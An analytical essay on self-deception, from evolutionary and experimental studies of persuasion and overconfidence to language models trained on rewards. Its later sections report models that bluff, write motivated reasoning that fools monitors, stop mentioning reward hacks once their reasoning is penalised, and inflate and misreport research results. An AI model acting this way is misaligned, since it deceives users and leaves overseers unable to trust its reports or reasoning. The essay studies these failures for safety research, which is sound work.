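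If an agent that plans ahead is also optimistic about B, it will explore when it shouldn't. With one pull left and a firm belief that B yields 0.8, it gives up a certain 0.5 for an average of 0.4. The loss can be much greater if a bad result is irreversible. An animal that assumes every unfamiliar mushroom is delicious will collect evidence quickly, but may die from eating a poisonous one before it can use that evidence.

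Planners still use optimism and bonuses because calculating the exact value of exploring becomes impractical when there are many options and steps. The advantage of a bonus over optimism is that the programmer can reduce it, or remove it where mistakes are dangerous, without changing what the agent believes about the world.

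## Self-deception as a means of persuading others

In the cases so far, a belief affected its holder's success only through the holder's own choices. A belief can also help its holder by changing what observers do. The theorem that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff doesn't cover this, because it assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. A man selling a car with a failing gearbox may do better if he never asked a mechanic about it, because if he knew about the fault, buyers might tell from his manner that he was hiding something.

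In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection favoured self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others. McKay and Dennett quote him calling the idea that selection favours ever more accurate images of the world "a very naïve view of mental evolution".

### How believing a lie could help

Trivers argues that because deception is common in animal communication, selection favours animals that can spot it. Selection then also favours deceivers that hide the signs that give them away, and one way to do this is to be unaware that they are deceiving.

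Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that deceiving themselves helps people persuade others. A deliberate liar may give himself away by his behaviour. He also has to keep two versions of the facts in mind, which takes effort and may slow him down when he needs to argue. Someone who believes what he is saying avoids both problems. If the claim turns out to be false, people may also punish him less for an honest mistake than they would for a lie.

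A car seller can come to believe that his car is in good condition by gathering, interpreting or remembering evidence in a biased way. He might avoid the mechanic, blame the grinding noise on cold weather, and remember mainly the trips that went smoothly. He never has to tell himself something he knows to be false. The psychologist Hugo Mercier finds the term "self-deception" misleading because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another.

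Whether this pays depends on what else the false belief affects. Leaving punishment aside, believing the claim is better than lying when

(d₁ − d₂) × V > C

where d₁ is the chance that a buyer rejects a deliberate lie, d₂ is the chance that a buyer rejects the same claim from someone who believes it, V is what the seller gains by persuading the buyer, and C is the average loss from acting on the false belief in other decisions. Suppose V is £1,000, and buyers reject a lie 30 per cent of the time but a sincere claim only 10 per cent of the time. Sincerity is then worth £200. If the seller also takes the car on holiday because he thinks it is sound, and loses an average of £150 through breakdowns, he still comes out £50 ahead.

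Critics whom McKay and Dennett cite point out that this loss can be much larger. For example, an animal that believes its own lie about where the food is can't go and eat it. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that conscious and unconscious memories can differ, so a deceiver might keep the truth in one and the falsehood in the other. That would reduce the loss if the unconscious memory still led the deceiver to the food. But the false belief would then guide little except what the deceiver said, so it would be more like a well-rehearsed script than a belief in McKay and Dennett's sense.

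### Experiments on persuasion

The first experimental test of Trivers's proposal came four decades later. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) measured how people gathered information for a persuasive task. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the researchers asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus for effectiveness. Some had to make him seem likable, some unlikable, and the rest conveyed whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. For some viewers, Mark began by recycling and returning a wallet and ended by punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

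People paid to make Mark seem likable stopped watching sooner if the videos that showed him favorably came first. They also ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. People paid to make him seem unlikable showed the opposite pattern.

These are the steps Trivers described, but they have a simpler explanation. A copywriter with no wish to fool herself would also stop watching once she had enough material. She would think well of Mark because she had seen mostly good deeds. The experiment doesn't show that people gather one-sided evidence because believing what they say will help them persuade others.

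Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, ran a stronger test, in which people stated their beliefs before they tried to persuade anyone. In Munich, 288 people took a 15-question intelligence test and competed in groups of four. Half then learned they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

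Since two people in every four are in the top two, the average answer should have been 50 per cent. It was 57.8 per cent among people who knew nothing about the meetings and 62.0 per cent among those who expected to persuade someone. This difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049), and it was no longer significant if the researchers left out one very pessimistic person in the first group. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 54.4 per cent against 60.8 per cent (P = 0.006).

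The next stage tested whether confidence persuades. Before the meetings, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from a virtual urn. For contestants in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and for the others only 5 were. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but one in four of the weaker contestants also got one. This random draw gave people who had done equally well different levels of confidence.

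Each contestant then told each employer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. The employers, who could earn money for accurate judgements, had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language. Among contestants with the same true result, those who drew a black ball got evaluations 5.7 percentage points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the evaluation by 0.32 points. About half of this effect came through the number contestants stated and half through other cues.

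So sincere confidence persuades people. But expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by only 4.2 points, which at this rate would improve an evaluation by about 1.3 points out of 100. So little self-deception would rarely change who won the €15.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, examined how the extra confidence arises. They gave 600 people a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half were first paid to estimate their results accurately, then to write an essay persuading reviewers they had done well. The other half did these tasks in the opposite order. The group that started with the essay estimated their scores 0.65 of a question higher, although the two groups had done equally well. They also overestimated, by 23 percentage points, the share of people they had beaten, compared with 19 points for the other group. However, participants on average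 slightly underestimated their scores, so some of the extra confidence about scores made their beliefs more accurate.

Some participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice before starting the first task. Those about to write a persuasive essay had got 80 per cent of their chosen questions right, compared with 67 per cent for those about to estimate their scores. Most of this gap came from the estimators picking questions they found hard, rather than from the persuaders picking flattering ones. In a laboratory version with 100 students, the persuaders did pick flattering questions, on which they had done 12 points better than on the test as a whole.

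Two other results fit the theory less well. Letting people choose their feedback did not significantly increase the effect of persuasion on confidence. Reviewers guessed higher scores for people who had written their essays first, but the difference was not significant once Soldà and colleagues took true scores into account. They still conclude from a further analysis that the added confidence makes people more persuasive.

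Experienced persuaders also come to believe what they argue. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign debaters to a side at random. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, so careless answers probably don't explain them.

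Debaters, however, prepare by thinking of arguments for one side, which could change their minds even if they had nobody to persuade. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They paid some people to write persuasive messages about a social issue and others to summarise the arguments for one side. If people deceive themselves to persuade others, the first group's beliefs should shift more. Zhang and Rand (2025), in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, concluded that a shift in belief is not enough to show self-deception. Their objection is weaker against the Munich experiment, where confidence rose before the contestants had made any case for themselves, although some may have begun rehearsing one.

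Scientific American reports a study that followed nearly 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but their athletic ability and mental health did not improve. Overrating their intelligence didn't make them more popular. Self-deception may not help people win trust, however. McKay and Dennett describe an experiment in which strangers talked briefly and then played a game where each could cooperate with a partner or cheat. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception.

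### Overconfidence in contests

Overconfidence can spread even if nobody else can detect it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger, but it is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength by a fixed amount.

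Suppose the error is 10 points, r is 8 and c is 4. An accurate animal knows its own strength, and an overconfident one thinks it is 10 points stronger than it is. Against accurate rivals, their average payoffs are:

| True position | Accurate animal | Overconfident animal |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger by 10 to 20 points | 8 | 8 |
| Stronger by less than 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Weaker by less than 10 | 1 | 1 |
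| Weaker by 10 to 20 points | 0 | −2 |

When the accurate animal is slightly stronger than its rival, it gives up the resource half the time because the rival looks stronger than it is. The overconfident animal always claims the resource when it is stronger, but it sometimes starts a fight with a clearly stronger rival and loses. If the four cases are equally common, the overconfident animal does better overall.

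In general, overconfidence gains r/2 − c/4 in the second row and loses c/2 in the fourth, so it spreads if r is more than 1.5 times c. Johnson and Fowler prove that above this threshold, the only stable population consists of individuals who overrate themselves by the size of the error. When they let the size of the error vary, the threshold fell to about 0.7 times c. Below that, underconfidence spread instead, and accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at the threshold. They also found that the best bias, whether toward overconfidence or underconfidence, grows with uncertainty about rivals.

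If every animal in the example is overconfident, there are more fights than if every animal is accurate, so the average payoff over the four cases falls from 3 to 2. Selection still favours overconfidence, because an accurate animal in the overconfident population would average only 1.75.

This advantage comes from the rule for claiming, which ignores how valuable the resource is. Johnson and Fowler stress that bluffing plays no part, because rivals cannot see how confident an individual is. An animal that judged its own strength correctly, and claimed the resource whenever its rival looked less than 10 points stronger, would act exactly as the overconfident one does. Like the hunter's distorted probabilities, the false belief is useful only because it makes up for a poor rule. Johnson and Fowler think selection may have favoured overconfidence because it is a simpler and faster way to reach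 the same decisions.

### A false belief as a commitment

A false belief can also help the person who holds it when rivals can see that they hold it. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally strong, and each wants something worth 8 units. A fight would do each of them 5 units of harm. Since each would win half the time, fighting gives an average of 4 − 5, or −1, while backing down gives 0. If Ann says she will fight, Ben has no reason to believe her, because she would do better to back down if he stood firm. But if Ann is wrongly certain that she would win, she expects to gain 8 − 5, or 3, from a fight. If Ben can see her certainty, he knows she will fight unless he backs down, so he backs down and Ann gets the full 8.

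Game theorists call this a commitment. Ann gains because her belief rules out a choice that Ben would otherwise have exploited. She has not deceived him, and he may know that she has overestimated her chances.

Soldà and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Aviad Heifetz and co-workers of how such beliefs could evolve. The model gives no reason to expect an agent's beliefs to be accurate once they can influence how others see the agent. Soldà and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gary Charness and co-workers in which people were more likely to overstate their strengths when doing so could deter opponents from entering a contest.

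The advantage shrinks as more people become overconfident. Two people like Ann would fight and average −1 each, while two accurate rivals who settle the matter by tossing a coin average 4 each. A mixed population is stable when 80 per cent are overconfident, and everyone then averages 0.8. Ann could also commit to fighting without holding a false belief. If she had signed a contract requiring her to pay a large sum for backing down, or enjoyed fighting enough, Ben would have the same reason to give way.

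### When others learn to discount it

Self-deception can stop persuading listeners once they catch on. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to give its owner extra time. Once the owner works this out, he subtracts the ten minutes and the trick no longer works. Similarly, a B+ means less than it used to because teachers give so many high grades.

People may keep exaggerating even when listeners discount their claims and nobody gains from it. If every job candidate overstates their chances of success by 10 percentage points, employers can subtract 10 and judge everyone correctly. A candidate who then reports an accurate figure will seem 10 points worse than she is. If some candidates exaggerate more than others, employers can't apply the same correction to everyone, and they do better to rely less on confidence and look for other evidence.

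In a third of the sessions in Munich, employers took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies before the meetings. These employers seemed to respond to contestants' true performance and not to their confidence. But hardly any contestants in those sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, so the researchers could not properly separate the effects of performance and confidence.

Checking can also be dangerous. Johnson and Fowler cite an argument by John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker that bluffing is more likely among animals with weapons, because an animal that wrongly calls a bluff may be seriously injured. And discounting doesn't help against a commitment, because Ann will fight even though Ben already knows that her confidence is unjustified.

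### What survives a strict test

In their survey, McKay and Dennett rejected most proposed examples of false beliefs that are useful in themselves. They found no good argument that delusions help people survive and reproduce. Belief in watchful gods might make people cooperate, but the experiments on this could also have increased cooperation by bringing cooperative words to mind.

The placebo effect also failed as an example of an evolved useful fiction, but for a different reason. Nicholas Humphrey proposed that the body holds back some of its defences until there are signs that help has arrived. Such signs were usually reliable in the past, so a sham pill that triggers the response exploits a system that evolved to respond to true information.

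McKay and Dennett did not accept Trivers's hypothesis because they knew of no direct evidence for it. This objection is weaker now, since the experiments on persuasion came later. The one candidate they accepted was positive illusions, and their best evidence for it concerns the believer's own health. In a study of men with AIDS in the 1980s, those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The researchers controlled for age, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health, but the hopeful men may still have been healthier in ways that nobody measured. McKay and Dennett also suggest that overrating a partner may help keep a couple together while their children are young. One study found that 95 per cent of people rated their partners above average.

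Even in these cases, they don't think selection favours falsehood itself. A parent whose child really is exceptional benefits from thinking so just as much as one who is mistaken. Selection could instead favour a tendency to hold certain beliefs whatever the evidence, and some of those beliefs will happen to be false. *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett's reply to their commentators, reports that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for any useful false belief, while others thought such beliefs were obviously widespread.

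### When it is better to know the truth and exaggerate

Someone who exaggerates in public but keeps accurate private beliefs gets much of the benefit of self-deception without making bad decisions elsewhere. The contestants in Munich could state any probability they liked. Among those with equal private confidence and equal results, evaluations were about 0.28 points higher for each extra point of stated probability. At that rate, a contestant who claimed 65 per cent while believing 50 would gain about 4 points, three times as much as the typical contestant would gain from self-deception. This comparison is rough because contestants who stated high probabilities may have differed in other ways.

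The comparison depends on how easily listeners can tell a deliberate lie from a sincere mistake. If the car seller deals with buyers by text message, and they reject his lies only 12 per cent of the time, then believing his own claim gains him just £20, less than the average loss of £150 on the holiday. In laboratory studies, people spot lies only slightly better than chance. Schwardmann and van der Weele suspect that these studies understate how well people spot lies outside the laboratory, where a liar may have to fool a spouse, a professional recruiter or a loan officer.

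Self-deception should therefore be most useful when speaking face to face with people who know the speaker well or have practice in detecting lies, and on subjects that rarely affect the speaker's other decisions. The experiments of Smith and Soldà fit this prediction poorly. Their participants wrote to strangers, who could not see any nervousness, yet the participants' beliefs still shifted. Perhaps people apply a habit suited to conversation even when they are writing, or perhaps it is easier to think of good arguments for a claim one believes.

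*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models the two strategies evolving together. Simulated players differ in how much they overrate themselves and how much they exaggerate to rivals, and they copy more successful neighbours. Bluffing always reached a higher level than overconfidence, because it scares off rivals immediately. In some simulations, a player caught bluffing could drop to the lowest levels of both traits in the population. When this punishment was certain and players were prone to conflict, overconfidence almost disappeared. Bluffing survived better, especially when players had many neighbours. However, the model assumes that players can bluff without showing any sign of it, which removes the advantage that Trivers claimed for self-deception.

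### Agents whose beliefs others can read

If others can read an agent's beliefs directly, a deliberate lie is always rejected, and the value of sincerity to the car seller rises from £200 to £900. Von Hippel and Trivers's reasoning then implies that self-deception becomes far more attractive, because the only false claims that pass inspection are those the agent believes. An inspector who rewards sincerity therefore favours both honest agents and agents that form convenient false beliefs. The same would apply to an artificial network if training rewarded it for what a probe found in its activations.

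The inspector could respond by examining how the agent formed its beliefs. Smith and colleagues recorded when people stopped watching the videos, and Soldà and colleagues recorded which answers they checked. A buyer who learned that the seller had avoided every mechanic in town would have good reason to doubt him, however sincere he was. The inspector could also penalise false claims whether or not the agent believed them, so that sincerity no longer reduced the punishment. Examining beliefs works less well if the agent still holds the truth somewhere the inspector doesn't look, as it might if unconscious memory can retain what conscious memory does not.

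Ann's overconfidence deters Ben only if he can see it, so commitment is easier when beliefs can be inspected. But if Ann can also read Ben's beliefs, he has the same reason to become overconfident, and if both do, they will fight.

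## Language models rewarded for pleasing a judge

The people and programs that judge a language model in training usually see only what it writes, much as the employers in Munich saw only how contestants spoke and behaved. Rewarding a false answer that pleases the judge might give the model a false belief, or it might change only what the model writes.

A false answer could be a misleading report or reflect a false belief, so telling which requires other evidence, such as the model's activations, the probabilities it gives to other answers, or the notes it makes while working. If these contain the right information and the answer doesn't, the answer is a misleading report. If the same mistake also affects the model's other decisions, a false belief is more likely.

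### Predicting text and pleasing a judge

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a certain phrase continues with "rain" 70 per cent of the time and with "snow" otherwise. A model that gives "rain" a probability of q has an average score of

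0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.7. The loss from any other q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as it was for the gamblers who bet in proportion to their beliefs. Pretraining therefore rewards correct probabilities, but they are probabilities about text. If three writers in ten complete a sentence with a myth, the model does best to give the myth a probability of 0.3.

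Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Take all the statements to which a model gives more than some minimum probability. Suppose it gives them 60 per cent of its total probability, although they make up only 50 per cent of the text. Scaling their probabilities down would improve its score, so training that can make such simple adjustments will remove the mismatch. (This is weaker than full calibration, because it concerns a single cut-off.)

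A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. If its training text never gave someone's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

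"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reports asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. A model with a firm false belief would presumably have given the same date each time, so the answers were misleading because they implied that the model knew.

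The next stage of training rewards whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and the model learns to write answers they approve of. In other versions of reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the final answer is correct. In 2023 OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right, but the match was less close after reinforcement learning.

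GPT-4 is several generations old, and the comparison was ambiguous even then. After pretraining, the probability of writing "B" is a prediction, but after reinforcement learning it is part of a policy. If B has a 0.6 chance of being right and C a 0.4 chance, a model that writes B with probability x, and C otherwise, is right with probability 0.4 + 0.2x. Reward pushes x towards 1, so the model looks certain of B even if it still represents the odds correctly elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that models' activations, and their replies to questions about their own knowledge, help predict whether their answers are right. The GPT-4 charts show that the answer probabilities became a worse guide to accuracy, but not whether any belief changed.

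### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target t, and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then earns an average of

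p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so guessing is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. The walker who came across a possible snake had the same kind of threshold.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. Each of the other 40 has four options, and neither model has any idea which is right. One model admits this. The other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong:

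| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that admits ignorance | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but by their formula it is 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 2/3.)

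"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank an admission below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

This argument shows what earns points, but it doesn't show how much test scores have shaped any particular model, because developers can train with one scoring rule and test with another. Some rankings may also have begun to reward caution. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, up from 30 for Google's previous model in the class above the cheaper Flash models. It attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance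 as an agent.

Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no direct reward for a false belief. To guess well, a model has to identify the most likely answer, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that answer is. A model that gives its best guess a probability of 0.3 and one that wrongly gives it 0.9 will write the same answer and earn the same reward. This scoring therefore maintains a model's ability to discriminate between answers, but not its calibration.

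Explicit confidence targets would restore that pressure. A model that faces a target of 0.5 on one question and 0.9 on the next needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to be right, as Okasha's animal would if it faced many decisions with different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. Researchers can check this by comparing its answers at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

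Several groups have trained models with penalties like these. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty λ teaches only one confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ). One earlier method, TruthRL, used a penalty of 1, giving a threshold of 0.5. Another trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method lets the user choose the threshold, and the paper reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

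So reward can make a model admit ignorance more often. That doesn't show that its beliefs have improved, since it may only have learned to report uncertainty it already represented.

### Scoring stated confidence

A developer can also require the model to state its confidence as a number and score the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

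where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the true chance is 0.6, a model that reports 0.6 gets 0.36 on average, while one that claims certainty gets 0.20.

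*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs a limit. A logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but its penalties can grow without limit. Suppose it replaces the squared error, and the model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.61, or −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer therefore scores better on average unless the model's best answer has more than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

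Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next lever in a series. With the logarithmic score, the model named a lever that didn't exist and stated a confidence of zero nearly every time, so its calibration was almost perfect even though its accuracy was zero. With the squared error, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.02 on average.

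*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares many such rewards. These are some of its results:

| Reward in training | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9% | 60% | 77% |
| Correctness only | 17% | 98% | 44% |
| Correctness and a scaled-down logarithmic score | 20% | 36% | 74% |
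| Squared error only | 0% | 5% | Not applicable |

In the last column, chance would produce 50 per cent. Rewarding correctness alone nearly doubled the number of right answers but made stated confidence useless for telling which answers were right. Scoring confidence as well kept most of that information, with slightly higher accuracy. But when the squared error counted double, only 7 per cent of answers were right. An honest attempt then scores p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberate mistake scores higher on any question that hard.

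If a model's stated confidence is 98 per cent but only 17 per cent of its answers are right, its report is misleading. It is unclear whether the model also has a false belief. The reward did not depend on the stated confidence, so that number could have risen during training while the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained on those activations could test this. If the probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones, training would have distorted only the stated confidence.

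### Claims that ignore belief

Human judges often can't check an answer, so their approval depends on how it sounds. Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant whether a phone is waterproof, and the product description doesn't mention it. If shoppers approve of "yes" 80 per cent of the time and of "I can't tell" 40 per cent of the time, then "yes" earns more reward whatever the assistant believes. A false "yes" loses reward only if the shopper finds out before rating the answer.

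The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) measures this indifference in language models by comparing a model's claims with its own estimate of whether they are true. Liang and colleagues tested models on questions about products and politics and on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models significantly more indifferent to the truth. Having models reason step by step before answering increased two kinds of bullshit in particular, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

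This is better evidence of misleading reports than an increase in false claims would be. If training had given the models false beliefs that they reported sincerely, their claims would still have matched their beliefs. However, the index's measure of belief also comes from the model's output, and a model's claims could separate from its beliefs while those beliefs were also becoming less accurate.

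Von Hippel and Trivers's reasoning helps explain why reward would separate what a model believes from what it writes. Believing his own claim was worth £200 to the car seller because buyers could sometimes tell when he was lying. A judge who reads only a model's answer can't look for signs of nervousness, so the model gets no extra reward for believing what it writes. This changes if the judge can also read the model's reasoning.

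### Reasons written for a reader

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other programs to monitor that reasoning for misconduct. Howe and Carroll (2025) report in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning, in which a model starts from the conduct that training rewarded and works back to a justification. They also report that this reasoning can fool the monitors.

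A model rewarded for recommending risky shares might later be told to be cautious. It could then write that shares are the cautious choice because savings lose value to inflation, and recommend them as before. This argument may produce the recommendation, in which case the model is acting on a false belief about the risk. Or the model may recommend shares out of habit, with the argument making no difference.

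The text alone can't show which is right, but a researcher could delete the sentence about inflation, or replace it with an accurate account of the risk, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stayed the same, the argument would be a misleading account of how the model reached the recommendation. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test when they altered the Sokoban agent's plans.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't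 part of any production model.

During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the beginning there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

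In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The model's written reasoning clearly became a less complete report of what it was doing, but the effect on its beliefs is less certain. It may still have represented these solutions as hacks and just stopped writing that they were, or it may have stopped representing them as hacks at all. Either change would avoid the penalty equally well, because the penalty applies only to the words. The second would be closer to human self-deception and harder to detect, since a probe for the model's recognition of a hack would find nothing.

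### Reports on their own work

Models that carry out long projects also have to report how well they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

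Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. If a useless method's scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, a single run will score 50 on average, but the best of ten will score about 53 on average. Their work records show that both models recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its final report, it mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its final report.

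The working notes contradict the impression that the final reports give, so this looks like misleading reporting rather than false belief. Owen and Bye are more cautious and leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The notes prove that each model had the right information at some point in the project, but not that it still used that information when writing the report, possibly much later.

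The reports also exaggerated how original the methods were. They described mechanisms in detail without making clear that these did little, and barely acknowledged existing work that the models' own reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue, so it is a good example of paltering. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned about the human method in training. It searched the code it was given for the method's name and partly rebuilt the method, but didn't mention that its work was based on an existing one. None of these tests compared the same model before and after reward training, so they can't show that reward caused the exaggeration.

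*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a better candidate for false belief. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If it had recognised the mistake, it could have raised the limit and run the experiment again. Nothing in the published account suggests that it did, but the case isn't conclusive, because a striking finding might also please a reader. Asking Astra to plan a follow-up experiment would help. If it kept the low limit, Astra would be acting on the false conclusion as well as reporting it.

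In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

This preference could be a sincere mistake about quality. In the earlier tests, a model put too much information into a graphic it was asked to design. A model that mistakes clutter for thoroughness will produce cluttered charts and rate them highly, even if it doesn't favour its own work. Researchers could test for this by attaching false names to the work. A model with poor taste would prefer the cluttered chart whoever was named as its maker, while a model that favoured itself would prefer whichever chart carried its own name.

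Kalai and colleagues note that four of the ten tests they examined use language models to mark answers, and that these models may sometimes accept incorrect bluffs. If a model that marks answers in training shares a false belief with the model that writes them, the reward will strengthen that belief just as it would a true one.
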